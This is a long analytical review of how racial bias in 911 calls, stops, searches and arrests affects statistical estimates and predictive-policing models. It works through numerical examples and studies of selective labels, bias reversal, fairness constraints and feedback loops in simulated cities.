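Δ = (S ÷ N) × (majority action rate per stop − minority action rate per stop).

Apart from the constant S ÷ N, this is the raw gap in the stop file. The problem that Knox and colleagues found in stop records therefore also applies here, and Δ can be positive just because officers stop minority people on weaker grounds.

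In practice, one call type can match several stop types. If every call type matched every stop type, the estimated stop rates for the precinct as a whole would be the same for every race. With partial overlap, the rates could differ by race, but the differences would come from how the types overlap, because the records don't include the race of people officers did not stop.

The imputation can also hide over-reporting by callers. In the earlier example of biased callers and even-handed police, Δ was +6 points, and police stopped 900 of the 2,000 majority people reported and 1,500 of the 4,000 minority people reported. If all the calls were of one type, the imputation would give 2,250 calls about majority people and 3,750 about minority people. The estimated action rates would be 16 and 12.8 percent, and Δ would shrink to +3.2 points. The imputation's assumption fails here because officers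 stop offenders more readily than innocent people, and the two groups' reports contain different shares of offenders.

The positive result in New Orleans is therefore compatible with biased callers, biased stops or both. The negative result in New York is somewhat stronger evidence of unequal treatment by police. Within a call type, stopping minority people on weaker grounds would tend to raise Δ, yet most of the significant values were below zero. The mix of call types and differences in conduct that the files do not record could still explain part of this result.

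### Calls without a suspect

The framework assumes that each incident involves one person of interest, but many entries in a call file don't involve anyone police might act against. New York's file contains entries from the public and "self-initiated entries" by police (NYC Open Data, *NYPD Calls for Service (Historic)*, 2023). Officers regularly radio their location and status to dispatchers, and the system stores these check-ins as calls (Chohlas-Wood and Hall, *Using 911 Data to Understand Police Deployment*, 2025). In early 2025, more than 15,000 entries a month recorded officers starting a patrol of a late-night subway train.

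Han and colleagues say they processed the data, but their total suggests that they kept many of these entries. They count between 6.4 and 6.6 million New York calls a year, close to the average of about 6.8 million in the complete file described by Chohlas-Wood and Hall, which has more than 51 million records for seven and a half years. Their three-year total for New York alone is 19.5 million. Vera Institute of Justice's *911 analysis civilian crisis responders* counts only 15.6 million calls from community members in nine cities, including all three studied here, between January 2019 and November 2021, though some cities supplied data for only part of that time.

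Local figures suggest what the extra entries are. According to Bushwick Daily's *Friday Fast Fact*, 18 percent of the entries for one Brooklyn precinct in the first half of 2021 were visibility patrols, and 10 percent were ambulance cases. Genuine calls often lack a suspect too. The Lens' *911 calls responded to by NOPD were rarely for violent crime* (2022) reports the Vera Institute's finding that only about a quarter of the calls New Orleans police responded to in 2021 were related to crime.

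If such entries remain in the analysis, the imputation treats each one as a report about a person and assigns that person a race. Entries from call types whose few stops mostly involved minority people add to the count of reported minority people and lower the estimated minority action rate. This would push Δ upward even if callers and police treated everyone alike. Entries whose matching stops mostly involved White people would push Δ downward.

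### Unreliable call types

The imputation also depends on each call type covering the same kinds of situations for every group. If call-takers code similar calls differently by race, as Pandey found in Columbus, a type such as "dispute" covers different situations for different groups, and the people officers stopped may not resemble those they did not stop.

The City of New Orleans' *Calls for Service 2014* notes that police may reclassify an incident for up to 36 hours, so its type can change after they respond. If officers revise the type more often when they have stopped someone, calls with and without a stop will be less comparable, even when they have the same type.

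### Precincts, intervals and the word "majority"

An average New York precinct has more than 100,000 residents, and an average New Orleans district has almost 50,000. Using areas this large as context could create or hide a disparity, as in the hypothetical town. The block-group analysis addresses part of this concern, but it cannot test the imputation because the missing races still have to be imputed from the stops.

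The confidence intervals treat the imputed numbers of White, Black and Hispanic people as actual counts. If a call type has 10,000 calls but only four stops, three of minority people, the imputation assigns 7,500 calls to minority people. If the fourth person had also been minority, it would have assigned all 10,000. The interval formula ignores this uncertainty. Such small numbers of stops are probably common in New York, where over three years the average precinct had about 274 stops that followed a call, spread over many call types. A wider interval would still not account for the larger risk that the people stopped differ systematically from those not stopped.

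The label "majority" does not match the population of either city in the main paper. In the 2020 census, non-Hispanic White people made up less than a third of residents in both New York and New Orleans, and more than half of New Orleans residents were Black. The formula for Δ works whichever group is larger, but the mismatch matters for the explanation. In a mostly Black city, many callers are probably Black, so a claim that the public over-reports minority people needs evidence about who calls and whom they call about.

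### What would settle the question

Han and colleagues acknowledge that their imputation is "clearly not yet perfect". For example, they say call-takers who hear a suspect's race may be more responsive to calls about some groups than others. They propose collecting recordings and transcripts of 911 calls to learn the race of the people reported. They also advise basing any reform on the latest data.

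The proposal is at least partly feasible. The City of New Orleans, in *Call for Service 2020*, directs people who want 911 audio to its public records system. In Columbus, Pandey deleted comments that officers added after they arrived, then extracted race from call-takers' written notes by searching for shorthand such as "m/w" for a White man. Pandey also removed officer-initiated entries, automated alerts, duplicates and other unsuitable records, which reduced 5.4 million calls to about 2.9 million.

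Even so, a large share of the Columbus calls had no information about race. Some callers would not give it, and others could not, perhaps because they had only heard shouting through a wall. Call-takers may also not have asked when the situation seemed low-risk. Recordings would therefore leave gaps, but researchers could test the central assumption without classifying millions of calls. They could take a random sample of calls of the same type from the same district and compare the race callers gave when a stop followed with the race they gave when none did. If the two differed, the imputed counts would be wrong, and the sample would indicate in which direction.

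No independent team appears to have repeated the three-city analysis. The two closest later studies, one by Huang and colleagues and the other titled *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, analyze New York stops but not 911 calls, so neither tests the claim about callers in New Orleans.

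## What a model trained on police records can learn

Recordings of 911 calls could show the race of more of the people callers report, but not which of them had committed an offence. The police files that developers use to train models also lack this information in every row. Models trained on these files estimate the chance that an incident leaves a record, which depends on both how often people offend and whom callers and officers notice.

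Let x stand for the features a model uses, such as place, time, age and past arrests. Then

r(x) = p(x) × a(x) + (1 − p(x)) × b(x).

Among incidents with features x, p is the share that involve an offence and r is the share that enter the record. An incident enters the record with probability a if the person is an offender and b if the person is innocent, so r = ap + b(1 − p). Training gives the model an estimate of r, but nobody can work out p from r alone, because a and b are also unknown.

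### One file, many explanations

Two places can have very different amounts of crime and produce the same file.

| | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Offences | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of offences reported | 50% | 25% |
| **Offenders in the file** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Non-offences | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Share of non-offences reported | 12.5% | 16.7% |
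| **Innocent people in the file** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

Each file has 2,000 reports and does not show which are about offenders. A model trained on either file learns that 20 percent of incidents lead to a report, but not whether 20 or 40 percent involve an offence.

The same number of reports could arise at any offence rate. If 70 percent of incidents were offences, and callers reported 20 percent of offenders and 20 percent of innocent people, the file would again have 2,000 reports. It is hard to believe that callers can't tell crime from innocent behaviour at all, but our reason for doubting it is general knowledge about callers, not anything in the file. If we assume that innocent people never enter the record, 2,000 reports mean there were at least 2,000 offences, but there could still have been as many as 10,000.

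Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who have a condition but no diagnosis yet. Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, assume that no healthy patient gets a diagnosis, which reduces the equation to r = p × a. They point out that doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the fit to the data unchanged, as does swapping the two. A patient without a diagnosis may be unlikely to have the condition, or may have it and be unlikely to get a diagnosis in time.

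More data of the same kind only makes the estimate of r more precise. Extra features don't help by themselves either, because they split the incidents into smaller groups, each with its own unknown p, a and b. Adding the stop and the action to the file introduces more filters, whose rates are also unknown.

### How the choice of label changes the answer

In the example of 10,000 incidents per group, a fifth of each group's incidents are offences, callers over-report innocent minority people, and police treat the groups alike. A developer could train a model on several different labels from that example.

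| What the model predicts | Majority | Minority | Minority ÷ majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report, among all incidents | 20% | 40% | 2.0 |
| Police action, among all incidents | 3.6% | 4.8% | 1.3 |
| Police action, among reports | 18% | 12% | 0.7 |
| Police action, among stops | 40% | 32% | 0.8 |
| A verified offence, among stops | 67% | 40% | 0.6 |
| **True offending, among all incidents** | **20%** | **20%** | **1.0** |

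The first two models would rate minority people as higher risk and the next three as lower risk, even though three of the five predict the same police actions.

"A verified offence" means that someone has established whether each stopped person offended, for example by searching for weapons. This label contains no errors, and 40 percent is the correct figure for minority people whom police stopped. That figure is a poor guide to everyone else, because callers' mistakes led police to stop many innocent minority people.

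Dividing the verified offences by all incidents would give 6 percent for both groups. The figure is far too low, but the comparison between groups is right because verification removes the innocent people and 30 percent of offenders in each group end up in a stop. However, police files don't contain the total number of incidents.

### When recording does not depend on the features

A model can still rank cases correctly if a and b are the same for every x and offenders are more likely than innocent people to enter the record. The equation then becomes r = b + (a − b) × p, so r is higher wherever p is higher.

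In the hypothetical town, 60 percent of northern incidents and 20 percent of southern ones involve an offence. If callers everywhere report 50 percent of offences and 12.5 percent of non-offences, they report 35 percent of northern incidents and 20 percent of southern ones. A model trained on these reports would correctly rank the north first, but it would show the north's rate as 1.75 times the south's when it is really three times as high.

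A model trained on arrests can misjudge where crime is higher if the share of crimes that lead to an arrest varies from place to place. Simple assaults in Memphis led to an arrest about half as often as those in and around Nashville, so Memphis would need about twice as many assaults to produce the same number of arrests. The model could easily rank the area with fewer assaults above the one with more.

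Weng and Engelhard tested how much this matters by simulating 4,000 patients, half of whom had a condition, and hiding half of the diagnoses. Methods that assume a constant a did much worse than the best alternatives when patients' features affected who got a diagnosis in time. When features had no such effect, nearly all the methods did equally well. Most methods did worse when the patients most likely to have the condition were the least likely to get a timely diagnosis. The same problem would arise in high-crime neighbourhoods where residents avoid calling the police.

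### When someone knows the filters

If an analyst knows a and b, the offence rate follows directly:

p = (r − b) ÷ (a − b).

For reports about minority people in the 10,000-incident example, this gives (40 − 37.5) ÷ (50 − 37.5), or 20 percent, which is correct. But the calculation is very sensitive to mistakes. Setting b at 36 percent instead of 37.5 would give an offence rate of 29 percent, and setting it at 39 percent would give 9 percent. The estimate becomes unstable when callers report innocent people almost as often as offenders, which is also when the records most need correcting.

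Victim surveys give a rough national value of a for some crimes, but no survey measures b.

Partial knowledge may be enough in some cases. Weng and Engelhard also tried a method that estimates p and a together. It failed completely when both could depend on every feature, but it did almost as well as a model trained on the true conditions when they restricted a to the features that affected diagnosis. The file still contains only the product of p and a, so the method also relies on the analyst assuming the right mathematical form for each. In policing, a developer would need to know which features affect recording. They could not safely leave out neighbourhood, race or age, and could not use the records to check their list.

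### Verified outcomes among people police searched

When officers search someone for a weapon, they usually find out whether the person has one, so for this offence the search result is close to the true value of C. But officers learn this value only for the people they search, a problem statisticians call selective labels. A model trained on search results can estimate how often similar searches will find a weapon. Using the model to decide whom to search in the wider population requires further assumptions.

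*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that more bias against Black people in police searches can lead a model trained on the records to give Black people lower risk scores. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. They assume that officers search a person when the chance of finding contraband seems high enough, and that biased officers accept a lower chance for Black people. They also assume that officers see things that never reach the file, such as how a person behaves.

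A numerical example shows why. Officers see 1,000 White and 1,000 Black pedestrians whose recorded details are identical. In each group, 100 people have a suspicious bulge in their jacket, which the records omit. Of those 100, 40 carry contraband, as do 45 of the other 900, so the true rate is 8.5 percent in both groups. Among White pedestrians, officers search all those with a bulge and no one else. Among Black pedestrians, unbiased officers do the same, while heavily biased officers search everyone.

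| What the model predicts | White people | Black people, unbiased officers | Black people, biased officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband, trained on searches only | 40% | 40% | 8.5% |
| Being searched, trained on everyone | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| A search that finds contraband, trained on everyone | 4% | 4% | 8.5% |

The first model overstates the risk of White people because its training data include only those with a bulge. It doesn't make this error for Black people, because biased officers search every Black pedestrian. If police then searched anyone with a predicted risk above 20 percent, they would search every White pedestrian and no Black ones. The accurate estimate for Black people required 900 extra searches, 855 of which found nothing.

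As most people expect, the other two models become harsher on Black people as officers become more biased. They learn from the officers' decisions, either alone or combined with the result, and count everyone officers did not search as a zero. In this extreme case the third model is exactly right about Black people but misses more than half of the White people with contraband, so its bias against Black people comes from errors about White people.

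Rambachan and Roth prove that these patterns hold in general and show that bias reversal still occurs when officers' judgement contains some random error. They then simulate the effect using New York stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which contain more than 350,000 searches. They treat the officer's stated reason for the stop as the information hidden from the model. They delete some searches to create training files with different degrees of bias, in which Black people make up between 80 and 95 percent of those searched.

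As the bias grew, the model trained on search results placed fewer Black people in the top half of predicted risk, while the models trained on officers' decisions placed more. This supports the theory, but the simulation includes only people New York officers really searched, so it can't show how the model would treat people officers would never have searched.

Bias reversal also applies to few policing tools. It requires an outcome that officers record without bias, and Rambachan and Roth note that officers who plant evidence on Black people or ignore it on White people would break this condition. Arrests and citations are officers' decisions, so models trained to predict arrests in a whole population are closer to the ones that inherit officers' bias.

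### Extending verified outcomes to everyone else

A model trained on searches can apply to the whole population under two conditions. People with the same recorded features must be equally likely to carry a weapon whether or not officers searched them, and officers must search at least some people with each combination of those features. The first condition fails in the bulging jackets example because officers acted on something they did not record.

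Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, prove that these conditions are enough to determine the best possible trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. Without any assumption about selection, the data give only a range of trade-offs. Researchers can sometimes still show that an existing algorithm can be improved, by constructing an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu, Molinari and Velez also warn that accuracy figures calculated only from observed outcomes may be misleading, including those developers produce to meet the EU AI Act's accuracy requirement.

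Lenders and doctors have run into the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes findings that tests on approved borrowers misrepresent how accurate and fair a credit model is for all applicants. It concludes that developers rarely have both the ideal outcome and a representative sample. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) concerns predicting acute heart problems from ECGs, where doctors decide whom to test partly on clinical information that the ECG does not contain. An officer who reacts to a bulging jacket selects people in much the same way.

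A model can also influence which outcomes police see next. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which repeatedly training on only the observed outcomes produces a model arbitrarily far from the right one.

### Repeated reports of the same event

Several independent reports of one event can be used to estimate how often people report such events. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) applies this idea to reports of fallen trees, potholes and similar problems. The first report shows that the problem exists, and the analyst counts how many more arrive before the city inspects or repairs it. If a group of potholes gets 250 further reports over a combined 1,000 days, each pothole is reported once every four days on average, so a new one will wait an average of four days for its first report.

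Liu and colleagues prove that the method would be impossible without the duplicates, because a small number of problems with frequent reporting could look the same as a large number with infrequent reporting. They applied it to more than 100,000 reports in New York and more than 900,000 in Chicago. In New York, residents of downtown Manhattan reported comparable problems about three times as fast as residents of Queens. Reporting was also faster in areas with higher incomes and a larger share of White residents.

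Police could try this for gunfire or a street fight, if they kept each caller's report separate. It would not work for most burglaries, which may have only one victim and no witnesses, or for drug possession, which people rarely report. The reports also have to be independent, because neighbours who discuss a noise before calling provide less information than the same number of neighbours who call without discussing it.

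Duplicates also can't show whether anyone committed an offence. Callers can easily recognise a pothole, but five of them can all mistake the same car owner for a thief. Correcting for such mistakes would involve working out how often the labels are wrong, and according to *InstanT* (2023), three informative labels for each case are necessary and sufficient for that. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves that three are not enough if they are still related once the truth is known. The five callers' mistakes would be related in this way because they all saw the same man pulling at the same door.

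A report, a stop and an arrest can't serve as the three labels either. An officer stops someone because of the report and arrests them only after the stop, so each label depends on the one before.

### Limits on the amount of error

An analyst who can't identify the filters may still be willing to assume a limit on how many offenders the records miss. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) calculates what follows from such a limit. One of its examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers can check its predictions only against new arrests.

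COMPAS has an AUC of about 0.69 for both Black and White defendants, so a randomly chosen person with a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one about 69 percent of the time. A score with no predictive value would have an AUC of 0.5. To keep the calculation simple, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova assume that arrests capture every Black reoffender and that police never arrest an innocent person. They then ask what would happen if some White reoffenders had escaped arrest.

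| White defendants who reoffended without an arrest | Possible AUC for White defendants |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| 5% | 0.63 to 0.76 |
| 12% | 0.51 to 0.84 |

In the last row, White and Black defendants reoffend at the same rate. COMPAS could then be almost useless for White defendants or considerably better than it appears, depending on whether the hidden reoffenders had low or high scores.

Conclusions about fairness can be even more fragile. In the arrest data, Black and White defendants with the same COMPAS score have similar rates of new arrests, so the score passes a standard test called calibration. It would fail if just 20 White defendants, all with a score of 8 out of 10, had reoffended without being arrested. This is a deliberately bad case, but the number needed rises only to 30 if these defendants are spread across three score levels.

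Reoffenders who escape arrest can also make a fair risk score look unfair. In data from Pennsylvania, a risk score seemed to overestimate the risk of White offenders. If 6.9 percent of White reoffenders escaped arrest, that could explain the entire discrepancy.

These ranges reflect what the data can't show, but their reliability depends on the limit the analyst chooses. Assuming no false arrests is a serious weakness in models of everyday policing. In the 10,000-incident example, 180 of the 480 minority people whom police acted against were innocent. A method that allows only for missing offenders would count all 480 as offenders.

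### Removing race from the model

If a developer removes race from the model in that example, the model gives both groups the same score. Han and colleagues assume that race and criminality are independent within a context, and if they are right, equal scores within a context are correct. The scores are still too high, because a model of reports would predict 30 percent for everyone when the true offence rate is 20 percent.

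Removing race also leaves every other effect of the filters in place. If callers in one district are quicker to report innocent people of any race, the model will rate that district as more dangerous. Independence between race and criminality doesn't prevent this, because it applies to people within one context, while a patrol forecast compares contexts.

Other features can also reveal race. Rambachan and Roth point out that removing race changes nothing if those features reveal it perfectly. If they reveal it imperfectly, removing race can raise or lower each group's average score. In the example of the bulging jackets, a race-blind model trained on the biased officers' searches would estimate the risk of contraband at 11.4 percent for everyone. For White people, that is much better than 40 percent, but for Black people it raises the estimate above the correct 8.5 percent.

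A developer might also remove neighbourhood. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that this can improve predictions of offending, even though it worsens predictions of arrest. If two people have the same number of past arrests and only one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably offended less often, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest. But heavy policing also makes a new arrest more likely, so a model that includes neighbourhood gives this person the higher risk score.

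The general rule is to leave out a feature if, among people who are alike in the model's other features, it is associated with more arrests but less offending, or the reverse. Developers can measure the association with arrests but not the one with offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore took the felony arrests that Gaebler and colleagues had also studied, and simulated later offending under different assumptions. Leaving out neighbourhood improved predictions of offending when people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and arrest record, and made them worse when people from those areas were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Extra features improve predictions of offending on average if the label differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to any feature.

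Errors can also pass from one tool to another. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* warns that a defendant may be mistakenly detained partly because police used inaccurate forecasting software. If police send more patrols to a neighbourhood because of a forecast, they arrest its residents more often, and those arrests may later raise the residents' risk scores.

### Equalizing error rates on recorded labels

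Instead of removing race, a developer can require the model to make errors at the same rate for each group. If the labels are wrong, this requirement can make a fair model unfair.

Suppose a rule flags 70 percent of offenders and 10 percent of innocent people in both groups in the 10,000-incident example. It flags 800 of the 2,000 reported majority people, or 40 percent, but only 1,000 of the 4,000 reported minority people, or 25 percent. The developer doesn't know who offended and treats everyone reported as an offender, so the rule appears to miss a larger share of minority offenders. To reach 40 percent for both groups without changing how the rule treats the majority, the developer would have to flag another 600 reported minority people. Only 300 of those not yet flagged are offenders, so at least half of the 600 would be innocent.

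Equalizing error rates can work when the labels are wrong in a simpler way. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) consider data in which one group's labels are accurate, but some of the other group's positive labels have been changed to negative at random. An ordinary model trained on this data may label everyone in the second group as negative. Blum and Stangl prove that requiring the model to correctly identify positives at the same rate in both groups can recover the best possible classifier for both.

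Leaving offenders out of the records at random doesn't change a rule's detection rate. If a rule flags 700 of 1,000 offenders and half of them are missing from the records at random, it will still flag about 350 of the remaining 500. So the best rule still meets the requirement, while a rule that ignores the second group's offenders does not.

The proof also requires both groups to have the same true rate of positives, the best classifier to be equally accurate for each, and the remaining noise to stay within limits. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data, provided the best classifier is fair and stable enough. Some police data may come close to these conditions. Blum and Stangl mention offences that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. The result does not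 cover innocent people whom callers or officers wrongly add to the record, or offences whose chance of detection depends on the features in the model.

Other methods estimate each group's label errors and correct for them during training. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) tested two such methods on an arrest dataset. The better one reduced the measured difference in error rates from 4.46 to 1.85, while accuracy fell only from 65.5 to 65.0 percent. But without a record of true offending, these figures can't show whether the model became fairer to innocent people.

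### Fair among stopped people, unfair in the city

Even with verified outcomes, a model with equal error rates among stopped people may have unequal error rates in the population. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 innocent people, and a model rates 100 people in each group as risky. Police stop 80 of those 100 in each group. They also stop 20 of the other 900 in the majority group and 320 of the other 900 in the minority group.

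| Innocent people | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by police | 100 | 400 |
| Stopped and risky-looking | 80 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged among those stopped, before adjustment | 80% | 20% |
| Wrongly flagged in the whole city, before adjustment | 10% | 10% |
| Wrongly flagged among those stopped, after adjustment | 20% | 20% |
| Wrongly flagged in the whole city, after adjustment | 2.5% | 10% |

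Before adjustment, the model flags everyone who looks risky and treats the two groups identically across the city. In the stop file, however, it seems much harsher toward the majority, because police stopped so many minority people who did not look risky. A developer can equalize the rates in the file by flagging only a quarter of the risky-looking majority people. An innocent minority person is then four times as likely as an innocent majority person to be flagged.

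In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) prove that, under fairly general conditions, if police stop people from one group on weaker grounds, a model adjusted to look fair among stopped people can remain unfair to that group in the population.

They tested the idea on New York stops of people suspected of carrying a weapon illegally. Their model predicted whether a search would find a weapon. They adjusted it in two ways. The first made it flag innocent people at the same rate in every group (equal opportunity). The second also made it miss the same share of people with weapons in every group (equalized odds). They then estimated how each version would perform across the city. The table shows the percentage of innocent people whom the model would target.

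| | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Every group, in the stop records | 11% | 14% |
| White, citywide | 11% | 15% |
| Black, citywide | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic, citywide | 15% | 19% |
| White Hispanic, citywide | 20% | 22% |
| Other, citywide | 16% | 17% |

In the stop records, the equalized-odds version also missed 20 percent of people with weapons in each group. Citywide, it would miss 22 percent of White people with weapons but 12 to 18 percent of those in the other groups.

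The citywide figures are rough estimates, because nobody has searched a random sample of New Yorkers. Kallus and Zhou weighted the stops so that the mix of groups and precincts matched census data. They had to assume that, within a precinct, residents of a given race would show the same signs of suspicion as the people of that race whom police had stopped. That is unlikely, since officers stop people partly because of those signs.

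With good population data, the same weighting can correct the adjustment, but only if the recorded features account for the link between being stopped and carrying a weapon. Rambachan and Roth assume they don't. If officers also react to things they don't record, weighting can make the training data match the population by race and precinct and still leave the model's risk estimates wrong.

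## Checks against known offending: simulated cities and measured speeding

Kallus and Zhou could only estimate how their model would perform across New York. In a simulation, performance can be checked directly because the researcher decides where every offence happens, hides some from the model, and compares its forecasts with the full list. The result applies to a real city only if offenders, callers and patrols there behave like the simulated ones. Outside simulations, the closest thing to a full list of offences comes from phones that record drivers' speeds.

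### Drug offences in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used PredPol's published method to look for drug offences. To estimate actual drug use, they built a synthetic population of likely drug users from public health data. They trained the model on Oakland's police records and then added whatever the simulated patrols found. The model kept sending patrols back to the same largely minority and low-income neighbourhoods, and its forecasts moved further from estimated drug use.

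The result depends on how well survey answers about drug use represent drug offences. As with national drug arrests, some of the gap between the records and the survey may come from differences in how openly people buy and sell. The result also depends on patrols finding more offences wherever they go, which is plausible for drugs but less so for burglary.

### Patrols that produce their own data

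*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the Oakland result with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball is a recorded incident, coloured by district. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds an offence, they add another ball of the same colour. In the simplest version nobody else reports anything, so a district without a patrol gains no records.

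Suppose two districts, east and west, have equal crime, and a patrol finds exactly one offence a day in whichever one it visits. The old records happen to contain three incidents from the east and two from the west. Five days might go like this.

| Day | Chance of patrolling the east | District drawn | Records afterwards (east, west) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | East | 4, 2 |
| 2 | 67% | East | 5, 2 |
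| 3 | 71% | West | 5, 3 |
| 4 | 63% | East | 6, 3 |
| 5 | 67% | East | 7, 3 |

The east now has 70 percent of the records, although the districts are identical. More days would not reliably correct this. Averaged over all possible sequences of draws, the east's share stays at its initial 60 percent, but in any one city it settles at a level that depends heavily on the first few draws. From that start, the share ends up within five points of the correct 50 percent only about 15 percent of the time, and above 80 percent about 18 percent of the time.

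If crime rates differ even slightly, the model eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime. In Ensign and colleagues' example, a patrol finds crime on 10 percent of visits to one district and 11 percent of visits to the other. The second district eventually gets every patrol, though a split in proportion to crime would give it 52 percent.

The runaway effect can be very slow, though. If each district starts with one record and chance plays no part, the second district's share reaches 90 percent only after about 35 billion records. For districts this similar, chance in the early draws matters far more than the runaway effect. Larger differences in crime speed up the effect, and so does discarding old records, because recent finds then make up more of the model's training data.

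Ensign and colleagues also simulated patrols with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, removing each ball with a 1 percent probability each day to imitate PredPol's limited memory. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents to the area with the second most, and then to a randomly chosen area.

| | Most records | Second most | Random area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past incidents in the records | 609 | 379 | 7 |
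| Estimated drug-use incidents per day | 3.69 | 2.82 | 2.36 |

The first area had 87 times as many records as the randomly chosen one, but only 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. It should have received 57 percent of patrols in the first comparison and 61 percent in the second. When the model learned only from what patrols found, it moved towards sending every patrol to that area.

Reports from residents reduce the error because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. If reports and patrol finds have equal weight, and residents report in proportion to true crime, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first area 60 percent of patrols in one comparison, an error of three points, and 66 percent in the other, an error of five. Feedback is therefore a much smaller problem for a system that relies heavily on accurate reports, but their accuracy is an assumption of the formula.

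Their remedy is to discard a larger share of the records from heavily patrolled places. Suppose the officer spends 90 days in the east and 10 in the west, finding one offence a day. The department keeps 10 percent of the 90 eastern records and 90 percent of the 10 western ones, which leaves nine from each. In their simulations, this correction brought both the urn and PredPol's method close to the right split, although PredPol's forecasts remained noisy. A department can make this correction because it knows where it sent its patrols, but it doesn't know how often people in each district fail to report offences.

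### Victim reports in a simulated Bogotá

PredPol's developers responded to the Oakland study by saying that their product did not use drug offences, traffic citations or arrests. The makers of a rival product, HunchLab, said that they relied on reports from victims. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) therefore tested a system that learns only from such reports.

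Akpinar and colleagues took their figures from a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, which, unusually, gives separate results for each of the city's 19 urban districts. Depending on the district, 5 to 18 percent of residents had been victims of a crime in the previous half-year, and 13 to 33 percent of victims had told the police. The researchers simulated six years of crime to match the victimisation rates, then deleted crimes at random until the share left in each district matched its reporting rate.

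They trained one model on all the crimes and another on the reported ones. Both models used a method similar to PredPol's and chose the 50 riskiest squares each day from a grid of one-kilometre squares. The artificial crimes came from the same kind of process that the models assumed, which kept other sources of error small. They ran the simulation 50 times, with 189 days of forecasts each time.

The model trained on all crimes gave every district about the right number of hotspots, but the model trained on reported crimes gave at least two districts the wrong number.

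| | Usaquén | Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
| Victims per 1,000 residents | 180 | 130 |
| Share of victims who reported | 13% | 28% |
| Reports per 1,000 residents | 23 | 36 |
| Predicted hotspots, as a share of the true number | 20% | 126% |

Usaquén had more victims per resident but fewer reports, so the model moved patrols away from it. Differences in reporting also changed how much crime a square needed before the model selected it. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15 percent of victims reported the crime, a square needed 2.7 times as much crime as in Kennedy. Akpinar and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simple moving average of past crime, so the error comes from the data more than from PredPol's method.

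Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hotspots in each district closer to the truth, but the hotspots were often in the wrong squares. Suppose two squares have eight crimes each, in a district where a quarter of victims report. By chance, police might hear of three crimes in one square and one in the other. Dividing by a quarter gives estimates of 12 and 4, so one square looks three times as dangerous as the other. Correcting this would take a reliable reporting rate for every square, and no survey is large enough to provide one. Surveys also usually ask where victims live, which may not be where the crime happened.

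A newer approach, used in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026), is to find similar areas using crime records and check whether an area's reporting pattern differs from that of its peers. The paper warns that such a difference is not an estimate of missing crime. If residents throughout a group of similar areas rarely call the police, none of those areas will stand out.

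The Bogotá simulation provides convincing evidence about geography but no direct evidence about race, because Akpinar and colleagues had no demographic information about the people surveyed. The errors also did not consistently favour richer districts. Usaquén is one of the wealthiest in the city, while Kennedy is working-class. US research gives no simple prediction either. In one study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44 percent of assaults in which both people were Black, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other racial pairings. Under-reporting could therefore draw patrols towards Black neighbourhoods in one city and away from them in another.

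The simulation also leaves out any effect patrols might have on deterring crime or changing people's willingness to call, and every report in it is about a real crime. Callers who mistake innocent people for offenders would add another source of error.

### Predictive and hotspot policing in Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's method with two ordinary hotspot maps in their February 2026 simulation of Baltimore. One map was based on the past month of crime and the other on at least a year. Neither Lum and Isaac nor Akpinar and colleagues had asked whether departments would do better with such maps.

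The simulation used the city's crime records as the true record of crime and replayed 300 days from January 2019. Each day the system assigned officers to neighbourhoods. One officer had a 50 percent chance of detecting a given crime there, two together had 75 percent, and three had 87.5 percent. The crimes they detected went into the next day's training data.

Semsar and colleagues varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the offences (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), and whether residents reported crimes. If they did, each crime had a 40 percent chance of being reported, wherever it happened. They ran each of the eight resulting settings 20 times. The table shows how often PredPol performed best on average over the 300 days.

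| Measure | Settings in which PredPol was best |
|---|---|
| Share of crimes detected | 7 of 8 |
| Smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in police numbers | 5 of 8 |
| Smallest gap between them in police relative to crime | 6 of 8 |
| Most even spread of police across all neighbourhoods | 6 of 8 |

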